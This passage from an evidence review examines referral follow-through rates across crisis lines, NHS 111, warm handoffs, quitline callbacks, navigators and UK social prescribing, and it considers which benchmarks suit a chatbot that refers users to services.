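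Of 975 patients who survived to discharge, 530 (54.4%) accepted the case management. 213 patients registered at a centre, which is 21.8% of all the patients and 40.2% of those who accepted. The hospital sorted the reasons given by the 445 who declined into psychological burden (43%), physical or practical limits (35%), and little insight or perceived need (22%). It did not record reasons in the same way for people who accepted but did not register, and their reasons could be quite different.

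Patients who had attempted suicide before or had a psychiatric history were more likely to register. Kim and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been more familiar with care, which would fit the pattern among the crisis line callers. The 21.8% figure counts only patients who registered, so it may leave out some who went back to a psychiatrist they already had. The researchers counted registrations whenever they happened, not within a fixed period.

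### People who ring NHS 111

NHS 111 is England's helpline for medical problems that are urgent but not life-threatening. Call handlers without clinical training ask questions set by an algorithm and tell the caller what to do, which is fairly similar to what a chatbot does when someone lists their symptoms.

*To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) linked London's NHS 111 records from 2013 to 2017 to the records of urgent and emergency services. It counted callers as following the advice if the next service they used for the same complaint was the right one. By that measure, callers followed the advice 49% of the time.

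The 49% compliance rate includes people whom NHS 111 told to look after themselves and who did nothing further, as well as people who let an ambulance come. The remaining callers, who had to contact a service or travel to one, did so about 37% of the time. The sample was large, but in two thirds of all episodes the records did not show what advice the caller had received.

Among callers told to contact primary care, 35% were recorded as doing so. This is almost certainly too low, because the linked records covered out-of-hours GP services but not ordinary daytime surgeries, so callers who saw their own GP during the day appear not to have followed the advice. The records show no further service for 54% of the callers with this advice. Depending on how many of them saw a daytime GP, the true rate could be from 35% to 89%.

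It is easier to check whether callers follow advice to go to an emergency department, but the results still differ by region. In London, 42% of callers given this advice went there next. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, found that 68.6% of adult callers given the same advice in Yorkshire and the Humber arrived within 48 hours, nearly all of them within four hours.

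The definitions probably explain part of this difference. In London, a caller who first went to an out-of-hours GP counted as not following the advice, even if the GP then sent them to the emergency department. In Yorkshire, any arrival within two days counted as following it. Counting callers who went to an emergency department, an out-of-hours GP, or an urgent care or walk-in centre raises the London figure to 65%.

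Some NHS 111 callers would have gone to an emergency department whatever advice they got. Lewis and colleagues found that 18% of people in the self-care group went to one within 48 hours, though this group also included callers who hung up before getting any advice. Attendance among callers advised to go therefore partly reflects what they had already decided to do.

Surveys show higher rates of follow-through than records do. Nakubulwa and colleagues cite a postal survey in which more than 80% of NHS 111 users said they had followed the advice. They also cite an international review of phone triage that found a median rate of 77%, based largely on what callers reported. People may forget the advice or remember it as matching what they did.

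Online advice should be the closest comparison, but there is very little evidence on whether people follow it. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a systematic review, found only two studies that reported on compliance. One was an NHS pilot that asked people what they intended to do. The other asked 192 patients about their intentions right after they got advice from a Dutch web-based triage system. Only 35 people answered a later survey, and 20 of them (57%) said they had followed the advice. If those 35 came from the original 192, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 92%, depending on what the others did.

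### Which rates suit a chatbot

This table lists the main rates. The crisis line rows count only people who used the service the counsellor had suggested.

| Setting | Who referred | Denominator | How researchers observed completion | Follow-up | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US primary care to specialist, 1997–99 | Patient's own physician | 776 patients | Patients' reports; physicians' reports | 3 months | 83%; 79% |
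| Large US health system, 2015–16 | Primary care physician | 103,737 scheduling attempts | Electronic records | No fixed period given | 35% |
| US crisis line to a new mental health service | Phone counsellor | 273 callers | Interview | About 2 weeks | 16% |
| US crisis line to a current or past provider | Phone counsellor | 147 callers | Interview | About 2 weeks | 67% |
| US crisis line to another phone service | Phone counsellor | 237 callers | Interview | About 2 weeks | 28% |
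| US crisis line to social services | Phone counsellor | 98 callers | Interview | About 2 weeks | 24% |
| Veterans Crisis Line to veterans' health service | Phone responder | 13,444 callers | Linked medical records | 7 days | 71% of new patients; 91% of existing ones |
| Seoul emergency department to community centre | Hospital case managers | 975 survivors of a suicide attempt | Fax from the centre | No fixed period | 22% |
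| NHS 111, London, to primary care | Call handler | 654,443 episodes | Linked urgent care records | Next recorded contact | 35% |
| NHS 111, Yorkshire, to emergency department | Call handler | 241,174 calls | Linked hospital records | 48 hours | 69% |
| Dutch web-based triage, any advice | Software | 35 survey respondents | Patients' reports | Not fixed | 57% |

The 83% in the first row is a poor benchmark for anonymous chatbot users. Those patients mostly had an appointment that someone else had made, insurance to pay for it, and a physician who knew them. The veterans' rates are also poor benchmarks, because they describe people moving between two parts of one organisation. The health system's 35% is low because of missing bookings and records, so it is partly a coincidence that it looks more realistic for a chatbot. Those patients' doctors had also started the process for them.

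For a user with no current care, the fairest comparison is the 16% of crisis line callers who went to a new mental health service, because they had been talking to a stranger and the service was unfamiliar. That figure is probably too high for a chatbot. The callers had already spoken to a human by phone and were willing to give an interviewer their contact details, while a chatbot user may have chosen the chatbot precisely to avoid a call. Adverts for a suicide hotline in US search results reached people who had not made the effort the callers had, and led to a call about 0.6% of the times they appeared. A chatbot's rate could plausibly fall anywhere between these two figures.

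If the chatbot suggests a helpline, the 28% for phone services is a better match than the 16%, since the person needs no appointment. For the tenant with rent arrears, the 24% for social services is an even closer match, although it is based on only 98 callers and comes from a US social service in 2006, not a British debt advice line. The NHS 111 rates are more useful for a chatbot that tells someone with chest pain or a high fever where to go today. They are little help in estimating follow-through on problems that a person can put off for months.

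Users who already have a therapist need a separate benchmark, and 67% is a reasonable one. If a developer combined them with users who don't have a therapist, the completion rate could rise only because more people with therapists had started using the chatbot.

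## Warm handoffs compared with handing over a number

When crisis line counsellors referred callers to a new mental health service, only 16% went. Many people who run health services believe that more patients attend after an introduction. Children Now (2025), a US advocacy organisation, acknowledges that a warm handoff cannot guarantee attendance but says research has shown that handoffs help engage patients. In one study it cites, completed behavioural health visits rose 7.5-fold among a group of children, which could mean a rise from 2% to 15% or from 10% to 75%.

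The strongest evidence is for assisted referrals, in which the referrer sends a person's details to the service and the service calls them. In randomised trials, far more people reach a service this way. The evidence on introducing people in a warm handoff is mixed, and most of it comes from clinics where staff chose which patients to introduce.

### Clinics that introduced some of their patients

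Taule-Nadal, in *The value of warm handoffs*, reviewed the charts of 197 patients whom an urban primary care practice had referred to mental health or addiction services. Of those who had a warm handoff, 45% attended their first appointment, compared with 24% of those with a standard referral.

Patients often can't stay for a long conversation after seeing the doctor, so a clinic at Henry Ford Health, a US hospital system, tried a shorter handoff. A member of the psychology team met the patient briefly and scheduled a later visit. Tobin, DePascale and colleagues (2025), in *Brief introductions to increase engagement with integrated psychology services in primary care*, report that 38.6% of 171 referred patients had this introduction. Of those who had it, 80.3% later completed a visit, compared with 57.1% of those who didn't.

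That study used McNemar's test, which is the wrong test for comparing two separate groups of patients. The percentages imply that 66 patients had an introduction and 113 completed a visit, and the published result of 28.99 is what you get from testing whether those two totals are equal. An ordinary chi-squared test of the two attendance rates gives 9.7. That is much weaker, but chance alone would still produce a gap this large only about twice in a thousand tries.

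The largest of these studies found no difference in attendance. *Warm Handoffs and Attendance at Initial Integrated Behavioral Health Appointments* (Pace, Gergen-Barnett and colleagues, 2018) examined the records of 2,690 patients with a first appointment at a Boston hospital that mainly serves people on low incomes. Doctors had introduced about a fifth of them. Of the introduced patients, 40.8% attended, compared with 40.3% of the rest, a figure calculated from the published counts. After adjustment for age, diagnosis, insurance, waiting time and other factors, the odds ratio was 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.18. At the top of that range, an introduction would raise attendance from about 40% to 44%.

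Front desk staff booked an appointment for the Boston patients who received no introduction, so the study compares an introduction plus a booking with a booking alone. It cannot show how either would compare with giving patients a phone number.

*Warm Handoff* (Lambeck, 2019), a student project at the University of California, San Diego, also found no direct effect. It compared 119 psychotherapy referrals that included a meeting with a behavioural health clinician with 826 that did not. In both groups, clinicians usually phoned patients afterwards to arrange the first session, and about a quarter of those they phoned never called back.

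In San Diego, only the delay between the referral and the session predicted attendance. Patients who had met a clinician had shorter delays, so Lambeck suggests that the handoff helped indirectly. But keen patients may return scheduling calls sooner and get earlier dates, so the shorter delays may partly reflect which patients had the handoff.

### How the choice of patients can mislead

Suppose a clinic refers 200 patients, 100 keen and 100 reluctant. Without an introduction, 60% of the keen patients and 20% of the reluctant ones would attend. The doctors have time to introduce half the patients. This table shows what a researcher would find in two invented cases.

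| Whom the doctors introduce | True effect of the introduction | Attendance if introduced | Attendance if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 keen patients and 20 reluctant ones | None | 52% | 28% |
| 20 keen patients and 80 reluctant ones | Adds 20 percentage points | 48% | 52% |

In the first case, a useless introduction appears to add 24 points, about the same as the gap in the Henry Ford study, while in the second, a very effective introduction appears slightly harmful.

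Clinics can have reasons to give warm handoffs to patients who are more likely to return, or to those who are less likely. In Taule-Nadal's sample, patients who lived within 20 miles of the clinic appeared most likely to get a warm handoff, and they presumably also found it easier to come back. At Henry Ford, the introductions were for people who could not stay for a full handoff appointment, according to a conference abstract on the same patients by DePascale, Berezin and colleagues. Even so, patients needed a few minutes to spare, and those who rushed off may also have been more likely to miss a later visit.

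Pace and colleagues suspect the opposite happened in Boston, where doctors may have reserved introductions for the patients they thought least likely to attend. The researchers adjusted for several diagnoses, but medical records rarely show that someone is disorganised or wary of therapists. The handoffs may also have varied in quality, because busy clinicians did not always have time to build rapport or explain the programme.

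A better comparison at the San Diego clinics would be between everyone referred while a behavioural health clinician was free for introductions, which was about 70% of the time, and everyone referred at other times. Patients are unlikely to have chosen their appointment times based on whether a clinician was free, and the result would not depend on which patients the doctor chose to introduce. Lambeck could not make this comparison because the records did not show when a clinician was available but was not asked to meet a patient.

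In *Examining the Utility of the Virtual Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care*, Fountaine, Iyar and Lutes (2022) randomly assigned 560 young adults with moderate depression or anxiety to watch one of three videos about a hypothetical referral. The odds of saying they would accept the referral were 1.42 times as high among those who saw a virtual warm handoff as among those who saw an ordinary referral at a standard practice.

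The third video showed an ordinary referral at a practice with its own mental health staff. The published version, *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care*, reports that this also made people more likely to say they would continue treatment, but less so than the handoff did. Some of the apparent benefit of an introduction may therefore come from having the therapist in the same building. All of these answers are proxies for follow-through, because the participants had no real appointments to attend.

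### When the service calls the person

The largest effects come from quitlines, phone services that help people stop smoking. In *Ask-Advise-Connect* (2013), Vidrine, Shete and colleagues matched ten Houston family practices in pairs and randomly assigned one in each pair to a new referral method. Staff at all ten asked every patient about smoking and advised smokers to quit. At five practices, they then offered smokers a card and encouraged them to call the quitline. At the five using the new method, they sent the quitline the names and phone numbers of smokers who agreed, and the quitline called them within 48 hours.

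At the practices that sent details, 7.8% of all the smokers staff identified enrolled in treatment, compared with 0.6% at those that gave out cards. Vidrine, Shete and colleagues' *Efficacy of Ask Advise Connect in a Safety Net Healthcare System* repeated the comparison in a second trial at ten Houston clinics, where nearly half of the patients had incomes below the poverty line. It also reports the share of all identified smokers who talked with the quitline, which is the referral completion rate.

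| | Clinic sends details and quitline calls | Clinic offers a card |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers identified | 7,237 | 10,722 |
| Talked with the quitline | 1,707 (23.6%) | 56 (0.5%) |
| Enrolled in treatment | 1,060 (14.6%) | 53 (0.5%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those who talked | 62.1% | 94.6% |

Calling smokers produced 20 times as many enrolments as giving them a card, and from a smaller number of smokers. The last row on its own would favour the card, because nearly everyone who rang the quitline unprompted was ready to enrol, while more than a third of the people it called were not.

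Nobody checked how reliably the nurses followed either procedure. The clinics that sent details recorded a higher share of their patients as smokers (17.9% compared with 15.2%), so their screening may have been more thorough. Neither problem could plausibly explain a 45-fold difference in conversations. The trial did not measure whether anyone stopped smoking.

In *Ask-Advise-Connect*, the clinic passed on smokers' details so that someone would call them. These smokers only had to answer the phone, whereas those given a card had to remember it, decide to call and find the time. This was still not a warm handoff, because the nurse did not introduce the smoker to the caller, and the smoker might wait two days for a call from a stranger.

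*‘Quitlink’*, a trial among people using mental health services in Australia, found a similar pattern in a much more willing group. A peer researcher offered the 54 people in the intervention group a call from the quitline; 48 agreed and 45 (83%) received calls. In the control group, 6 of 55 people (11%) contacted the quitline themselves. The intervention group also had access to free nicotine replacement and a dedicated counsellor, so the call may not explain the whole gap. Because everyone had agreed to join a smoking trial, the 11% is probably well above the share of smokers in general who would contact a quitline after being given a card.

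### An offer with an appointment attached

In *Screening and brief intervention for obesity in primary care*, Aveyard, Lewis and colleagues (2016) tested an offer that took a doctor about 30 seconds. They enrolled 1,882 people with obesity who had come to see one of 137 doctors in England about something else. At the end of the consultation, the doctor opened a sealed envelope that assigned the patient to one of two groups. Doctors told patients in one group that losing weight would benefit their health. They offered patients in the other group a referral to a free 12-week weight management programme, made sure that anyone who accepted left with an appointment, and invited them back in four weeks.

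Of the 940 patients who got the offer, 722 (77%) accepted and 379 (40%) attended a programme. Of the 942 who got advice, 82 (9%) attended one. After a year, the group with the offer had lost 1.43 kg more on average, which Aveyard and colleagues attribute mainly to its greater use of the programme. This is one of the few referral trials to follow people long enough to show that getting more of them to a service left them better off.

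The effect of the appointment itself is hard to isolate because patients in the advice group got neither a phone number nor the offer of a free place. The offer alone might have brought many people in. The follow-up visit probably contributed little, since doctors reported that patients very rarely came back for it. Almost half of the people who accepted the referral did not attend, even though they had a booking.

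Patients in the trial had not brought up the subject themselves, but 81% found the conversation both appropriate and helpful, and only four found it neither. This is also some reassurance for doctors, who often worry about causing offence.

### Navigators who keep in touch

A navigator, like a link worker in the UK, stays in contact with someone after a referral and helps with whatever gets in the way. Between 2010 and 2012, researchers tested navigators with callers to 2-1-1, a US helpline that directs people to local services. They identified callers who needed a cancer screening test or help to quit smoking, and randomly assigned them to a spoken referral alone, the same referral plus a tailored reminder by post, or the same referral plus a navigator who phoned them.

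A month later, 18% of people who got only the spoken referral said they had contacted a service, compared with 24% of those who also got the reminder and 34% of those with a navigator. The figures are self-reports from 772 people. If the three groups were similar in size, the six-point gain from the reminder could easily be due to chance, but the 16-point gain from the navigator is unlikely to be.

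The 18% looks very low compared with how often callers to the same kind of helpline follow up on the problems they called about. Boyum, Kreuter and colleagues (2016), in *Getting Help from 2-1-1*, followed 1,235 callers in Missouri. A month after the call, 93% remembered getting a referral, 91% had tried to contact the service and 82% had reached it. Even if each percentage covers only the people who completed the previous step, about 69% of all callers reached a service after a cold referral. These callers had called for help with a problem, while those in the cancer trial were told about a need they had not raised.

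Navigation had a much smaller effect in two trials with people who had pressing needs and a good list of services. In *Effects of In-Person Assistance vs Personalized Written Resources About Social Services*, Gottlieb, Adler and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 611 families at a children's urgent care clinic in San Francisco. Every family got written information on services for the problems it considered most important. Half also got a navigator, who helped them book appointments and fill in forms, then contacted them every two weeks for up to three months.

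Six months later, the number of problems per family, such as unstable housing or a shortage of food, had fallen by 1.74 in the navigator group and 1.28 in the written group. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, and about 62% to 64% of both groups said their most important problem was no longer an issue. The trial didn't measure contact with services, so we can't tell whether the navigators helped more families reach them. It also had no group without help, so some of the improvement in both groups might have happened anyway.

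The written information was better than an ordinary leaflet because navigators highlighted the services that matched each family's priorities and, where they could, named a person to contact. A chatbot with a reliable directory could produce something similar, so the result is encouraging for well-prepared cold referrals.

### A large trial that did not raise service use

CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health insurance programmes, tested navigation on a much larger scale in its Accountable Health Communities model, which ended in 2023. Local organisations screened more than a million patients for trouble with housing, food, transport, utility bills or violence. One part of the programme covered patients who had at least one of these problems and had visited an emergency department at least twice in the past year. All of them got a list of suitable community services,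 and a randomly assigned group was also offered a navigator, who was supposed to contact them within two weeks, agree a plan and help set up appointments.

In CMS's *AHC Second Evaluation Report*, about half of survey respondents in both the navigation group and the control group reported using a community service in the following six months, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 27% of the navigation group and 26% of the control group answered the survey. This low response rate makes the figure of about half uncertain, but it would hide a benefit from navigation only if different kinds of people had replied in the two groups, and the respondents looked broadly similar.

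Some later descriptions are more positive. CMS's *Accountable Health Communities Model*, a two-page summary of the next evaluation, reports "moderate increases" in connection to services. Beil, He and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable Health Communities (AHC) Model Evaluation Final Report*, call the evidence mixed. The survey's randomised comparison is the best guide to whether navigation made a difference, and it found no overall gain. The offer of navigation was associated with somewhat higher service use among Black patients and slightly lower use among patients in the most deprived areas.

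Many people in the navigation group received little navigation. Of the patients eligible for it, 77% accepted, and navigators closed 29% of their finished cases because they could not reach the person after three attempts. If a little over half of the group got real help and it raised their use of services by 10 percentage points, the average gain across the whole group would be only 5 or 6 points. The pandemic also disrupted the programme, and three quarters of the local organisations slowed or stopped navigation at some point.

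A shortage of services was probably more important. People who wanted services but could not get them described long waiting lists for housing, income limits and a lack of transport to food banks. CMS did not allow the local organisations to spend programme money on the services themselves, so a navigator could help someone join a housing list but could not shorten the wait. The Texas quitline, by contrast, had counsellors ready to call each smoker within two days.

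The quitline trials also started from a much lower rate. If half of the people given a list already use a service, help with making contact can only increase use among the other half, many of whom may be ineligible or already have help from relatives. When 0.5% of people call on their own, nearly everyone who might benefit has yet to be reached. Assisted referral therefore seems most useful for people who are willing to accept help but unlikely to seek it, provided the service has room for them. In the tenant's case, for example, the debt advice line might have no adviser free to call him back.

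Still, total health spending was 3% lower for Medicaid patients offered navigation and 4% lower for Medicare patients offered it, and hospital use also fell. Beil and colleagues suggest that navigators built trust and reminded people about medical appointments. If so, they helped patients in ways that a count of completed referrals to community services would not measure.

### Which parts of a handoff matter

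A warm handoff often combines a personal introduction, a transfer of details, a booked time and a short wait. Sometimes the referrer also checks in later. Few studies change only one of these parts, so the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Transferring a person's contact details** so that the service calls them has the best causal evidence. Two trials that randomised clinics support it, and a smaller trial had a similar result. Software can make the transfer, as in the Houston clinics, where a nurse clicked a link in the patient's electronic record. *Creation of an mHealth Infrastructure*, a protocol for a trial with cancer patients, describes a digital tool modelled on the same method. A chatbot would need the user's consent, their phone number (which a clinic already has) and a service that had agreed to call.

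That agreement may be difficult to get. Vidrine and colleagues warn that US quitlines would have to expand if many clinics adopted the method. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Automated Smoking Treatment for People With HIV* reports that state quitlines have since had significant budget cuts and that some states have temporarily closed theirs.

**A booked time** has partial support. In the weight management trial, an offer with a booking worked far better than advice, but the trial did not measure how much the booking itself added. In Boston, every patient had a booking and about 60% did not attend. An AI system could book a slot if a service gave it calendar access, but the user might still not turn up.

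Almost every study that examined waiting time found higher attendance when the wait was shorter. In Boston, 82% of patients attended when the appointment was on the day of the referral, 40% when it was up to 30 days later, and 29% when it was more than 30 days later. *Evaluation of a brief intervention*, a study of a clinic for people with personality disorder, reports that 84% of 191 referred patients attended at least one session. Most of those with recorded dates were offered an appointment within a week, but the study had no comparison group.

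None of these clinics assigned waits at random, and patients who agree to stay for a same-day appointment are already in the building and willing to talk. This is less of a problem when comparing the two longer waits in Boston, but the difference between them also matters less. If patients who waited more than 30 days had attended at the same rate as those who waited up to 30 days, overall attendance would have risen only from about 40% to 43%.

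Delay may also affect people differently. *Getting them through the door*, a paper on training for parents of children with behaviour problems, notes that some families feel the problem has eased by the time of the appointment, while others are in greater distress. Distressed families are less likely to attend, even though they often need the help most. An AI system cannot create appointments, but it could check which suitable service has the earliest one.

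**A later check-in** has some support from randomised trials. The 2-1-1 navigators nearly doubled the share of callers who contacted a service, but they also coached people and helped them with obstacles. *Effect of reminder phone calls in the language of origin*, a Norwegian trial among immigrants from Pakistan and Somalia, found that a phone call in the person's first language raised participation in bowel cancer screening from 11% to 24%. Participants had to use a test kit but didn't have to meet anyone, and the language of the call may have mattered as much as the reminder.

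A check-in also gives people a second chance to accept. *A brief intervention for weight management in primary care*, the protocol for the trial in England, mentions an earlier trial in which some people agreed to a referral but used it only after a follow-up and a second referral. A chatbot could easily ask users whether they had made the call, if they came back or had agreed to receive messages. But in these trials human callers made a clear difference, while the posted reminder, which is closest to an automated message, had a small and uncertain effect.

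**A personal introduction** has the weakest causal evidence of the five. The clinic studies had conflicting results, and the randomised video research measured only what people said they would do. An introduction may still help, particularly when a patient trusts the doctor and fears the therapist, but a chatbot might not be able to make a stranger seem as credible.

A warm handoff also requires someone who is free to meet the person being referred. Among 17 US primary care practices, the five that mainly used warm handoffs had more behavioural health staff for each doctor and kept shorter, more flexible appointments. An AI system could bring an adviser into the chat only when one was free.

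## What UK social prescribing shows

In UK social prescribing, a GP who thinks that debt, poor housing or loneliness is affecting a patient's health can refer the patient to a link worker, whose whole job is to find out what people need and help them reach community groups, advice services or other support. The tenant with rent arrears and low mood would be a typical candidate.

Someone referred through social prescribing has to meet with a link worker and then go to the service the link worker suggests. A programme can do well at one step and badly at the other, but England's national records mostly cover what happens before the person reaches the link worker.

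### From the GP to the community group

A GP or nurse usually raises the idea of social prescribing in a consultation and asks for the patient's consent, according to *What is the best way to evaluate social prescribing?*, a feasibility study for a national evaluation. The link worker then contacts the patient, assesses their needs and refers them onward. Social workers and charities can also refer people, and some people refer themselves.

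England began paying for link workers nationally in 2019. By June 2025 it had the equivalent of more than 3,390 working full-time, according to *Inequalities in referrals to social prescribing from primary care in England* (Agboraw, Wilding and colleagues, 2026). *Changes in healthcare use and cost associated with referrals to social prescribing* (Wilding, Munford and colleagues, 2026) reports that each patient was supposed to have six to twelve contacts with a link worker over three months, but cites an estimate that the usual number is about four.

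Some programmes don't use a link worker. *What approaches to social prescribing work, for whom, and in what circumstances?* (Husk, Blockley and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 109 studies and sorted the programmes into four models.

| Model | What happens | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The GP practice gives the patient information about a service (signposting) | 4 |
| 2 | The practice refers the patient directly to an activity | 59 |
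| 3 | The practice refers the patient to a link worker, who connects them with an activity | 10 |
| 3+ | The link worker's support is flexible and led by the patient, who can come back for more | 8 |

Of the 59 studies on direct referral, 50 were about exercise programmes. Only 18 studies covered link workers, and others were general overviews or did not report a model. Much of what researchers know about social prescribing therefore comes from studies of GPs referring people to exercise programmes.

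### Enrolling, engaging and staying

Husk and colleagues carried out a realist review, a method for explaining how a programme works and for whom rather than averaging its effects. They divided success into three stages, enrolling (agreeing to the referral), engaging (attending the first session) and adhering (continuing to attend). They drew 40 "if-then" statements from the studies, and an expert group chose six for closer examination, two for each stage.

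Patients may be more willing to enrol if they believe the activity will help them and the referral matches their needs and expectations. They can also respond differently to a GP's advice. In one study in the Netherlands, many Dutch participants saw the advice as only a recommendation, while many migrant participants joined because the GP had told them to. Some patients were afraid of an unfamiliar place or of making their condition worse, and referrers could reassure them by explaining what would happen at the activity.

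People are more likely to attend a first session if they can get to it and have someone's support. Cost, distance, opening hours and transport all matter, and in one study of exercise referral, only car ownership and deprivation were significantly correlated with uptake. Support can start with a leaflet that explains the activity and gives contact details. A link worker can also phone a few days after the referral or, for the most intensive support, go to the first session with the person.

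Once people start attending, a skilled leader and a noticeable change in their condition affect whether they keep coming. In one exercise scheme, people who expected the most improvement were the least likely to finish. A GP or a chatbot that oversells a service might therefore persuade more people to enrol but leave more of them disappointed.

These statements are useful for designing a programme but weak as findings, because a statement like "If there is a significant change in a patient's condition, this may affect adherence" would fit almost any result. When Husk and colleagues looked beyond social prescribing for evidence on helping people get to a first session, they found very few studies. They conclude that the research cannot show which model works best, although they think signposting alone is unlikely to be enough for people with mental health needs.

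### Going along with the person

White, Bell and colleagues (2022), in *More than signposting*, studied what happens when people have to make contact themselves. They interviewed managers, link workers, referrers, clients and charity staff connected with a service in a northern English city. The service received 2,199 people in three years. GPs referred only 4.2% of them and social workers 20%, while 28% referred themselves, some perhaps at a GP's suggestion.

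Some professionals treated self-referral as a test of motivation. One GP thought that people who would not contact the service themselves were unlikely to benefit much from it. A charity worker preferred self-referral because fewer people missed their appointments. But self-referral leaves out people who never call, such as nearly all the Houston smokers who got only a quitline card.

Clients described obstacles that had little to do with motivation, such as distress, social anxiety and difficulty using the phone. One client wanted the link worker to contact some groups, but the link worker did not, and the client never went to any of them. Another client was asked by the link worker whether he wanted to go to an agency. The link worker offered to arrange it and promised to call him the next day. He got an appointment and went to it. A charity worker who used to tell people which services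 to contact began making the referrals for them after several said they had forgotten to get in touch.

Signposting did suit some people, such as those who were acutely ill or caring for a sick parent, because they could keep the contact details and get in touch months later.

The service also increasingly offered "buddying", in which the link worker went with the client to the first session. Clients welcomed this, and one said they had needed someone with them to get through the door. But link workers usually did it only once, and some clients never went back. One social worker thought a client would have settled in if somebody had kept going with him for a while. A manager worried that clients would come to depend on the link worker.

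Interviews at one service can show why people get stuck but not how many do. The researchers struggled to recruit clients and recommend that future studies include people who miss their first appointment. The study also did not cover the tenant's most urgent problem, because the service sent debt, benefits and housing problems to a separate welfare team.

### How many people refuse

*National roll-out of social prescribing in England's primary care system* (Bu, Burton and colleagues, 2025) scales up results from the records of 1.2 million patients to the whole country. It estimates that GPs referred 1.3 million people in 2023, and that 5.5 million consultations had led to a referral by the end of that year. The 5.5 million includes people referred more than once (National Academy for Social Prescribing, *New study tracks five years of social prescribing growth*, 2025). The original NHS goal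 was 900,000 people by 2023/24.

Men, White patients and older patients were more likely to refuse. The refusal rate fell from 22% in 2019 to 12% in 2023. Patients may have become more willing, or GPs better at explaining the offer, but record-keeping may also have contributed to the fall. Bu and colleagues counted a refusal only when a practice entered the code for "social prescribing declined". Practices had a financial incentive to code referrals, so they may have recorded acceptances more carefully than refusals.

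Agboraw and colleagues identified 515,892 patients with any code for an offer, a refusal or a referral between July 2019 and March 2024, and found that 77.7% had a referral on record. The other 22.3% include people who refused and people whose records show an offer but no outcome. In a survey of adults aged 50 and over, 495 people reported a referral and 435 of them (88%) had accepted it (Fancourt and Steptoe, 2025, *Can social prescribing reach patients most in need?*). That is close to the national figure, although people who dismissed the suggestion may have forgotten it.

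### Two handoffs, two attendance rates

Some people accept a referral but never meet the link worker. In the systematic review *Social prescribing* (2017), Bickerdike and colleagues found that between 50% and 79% of people attended their first link worker appointment in the programmes that reported it. In *The impact of a social prescribing service on patients in primary care* (2017), Carnes, Sohanpal and colleagues reported a higher rate at a service used by 22 GP practices. Of 585 people referred, 14% had no contact, 69% had one consultation and 17% had more. Some of those who never engaged did not understand why their GP had referred them.

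Much less is known about the second handoff, from the link worker to the activity. In Bickerdike and colleagues' review, only two studies reported attendance at the activity the link worker had suggested, and the rates were 58% and 100%. The 100% rate probably depends heavily on who was counted.

| Step | Who is in the denominator | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Has a referral on record (Agboraw and colleagues) | 515,892 patients with a code for an offer, refusal or referral | 78% |
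| Accepts the referral (Fancourt and Steptoe) | 495 adults aged 50 and over who reported one | 88% |
| Attends a link worker appointment (Bickerdike and colleagues) | People referred to several programmes | 50% to 79% |
| Has at least one consultation (Carnes and colleagues) | 585 people referred to one service | 86% |
| Attends the suggested activity (Bickerdike and colleagues) | People referred onward in two programmes | 58% and 100% |

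Suppose that 79% of the people referred to a programme met the link worker, and 58% of those then attended an activity. Fewer than half of the people referred (46%) would have attended an activity, but a programme that reported only link worker appointments would appear to lose about one person in five.

Official evaluations have not filled this gap. Ecorys's *Evaluation of the new Voluntary, Community and Social Enterprise Health and Wellbeing Programme* (2021) covered 23 government-funded schemes. Its section on client attendance gives the ages and health limitations of 2,437 clients but no attendance rate. Only about a tenth of the records include follow-up wellbeing scores, because schemes struggled to reach people who had left. One policy expert told Ecorys that the results of onward referrals were the hardest to track.

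Some schemes placed link workers in GP surgeries so that they could take a referral during the patient's appointment. Staff thought this "warm handover" helped vulnerable or nervous people most, but Ecorys did not test whether more of these people attended as a result.

### Health care use after a referral

Wilding and colleagues compared 168,699 patients referred between July 2019 and March 2022 with 1.3 million similar patients who weren't referred. In the first six months, referred patients had 2.25 (24%) more health care contacts (appointments and hospital admissions). Over a year, the difference shrank to 0.31. Referred patients also had 0.048 fewer GP appointments over the year, which is one fewer for every 21 people.

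The researchers suggest that social prescribing first reveals unmet needs and then moves people towards more suitable support. The choice of comparison patients could also explain the pattern. Wilding and colleagues matched the groups on how often they had used primary care in the previous six months, but over the previous year the referred patients had averaged 19.1 health care contacts and the comparison patients 15.5. Many of the comparison patients may have used care unusually often in those six months and then gone back to normal. The analysis adjusted for earlier use, but when the researchers also matched patients on the previous year's primary care contacts, the early rise was smaller and the fall in GP appointments was no longer statistically significant.

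The bigger problem for measuring follow-through is that Wilding and colleagues could see only that a GP had made a referral. Their results average together people who worked with a link worker for months and people who never answered the phone.

GP practices have codes for recording that a social prescribing plan has been reviewed or completed, but they aren't paid to use them. They were paid for referrals, which jumped in March 2021, just before a payment deadline. Wilding and colleagues warn that the payments may have encouraged inappropriate referrals. They call for better links between social prescribing systems and health records so that researchers can study uptake and completion.

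### When the service has a queue

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, advises people on debt, benefits and housing, so it receives many of the people link workers refer. In the year to October 2022, it recorded nearly 13,000 clients referred by link workers, 14% more than the year before. That was just under 1% of its clients, and probably an undercount, because it relied on clients mentioning the referral.

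The National Association of Link Workers surveyed 176 link workers for Citizens Advice's *Exploring social prescribing referrals & impact on information, advice and guidance services* (2023). Nine in ten said they had referred or signposted more people to services over the previous year. Several described services that could not cope. One said they often couldn't get through to Citizens Advice by phone, and nobody answered the line for people making a first claim for Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. Another mentioned waits of more than six months.

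Long waits also make it harder to find out what happened. Some link workers could support a person for 12 weeks at most, so they had to close the case before the service had seen the client. Of the 176 respondents, 51 (29%) had no way of knowing whether clients followed through. The rest mostly phoned the client or asked the service, and few had a formal process for this. The survey went out through the association's networks, so its percentages may not represent all link workers. But the respondents' accounts show how a willing client with a dedicated helper can still get no advice.

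Some link workers responded by filling in benefit forms themselves, without the training or insurance to do so. One local Citizens Advice office had a better arrangement, in which the social prescribing scheme paid for two advisers to work across six GP surgeries in deprived areas. They helped 430 people in a year, most of them face to face. The arrangement added advice as well as referrals, which the US navigation programme for Medicare and Medicaid patients could not do.

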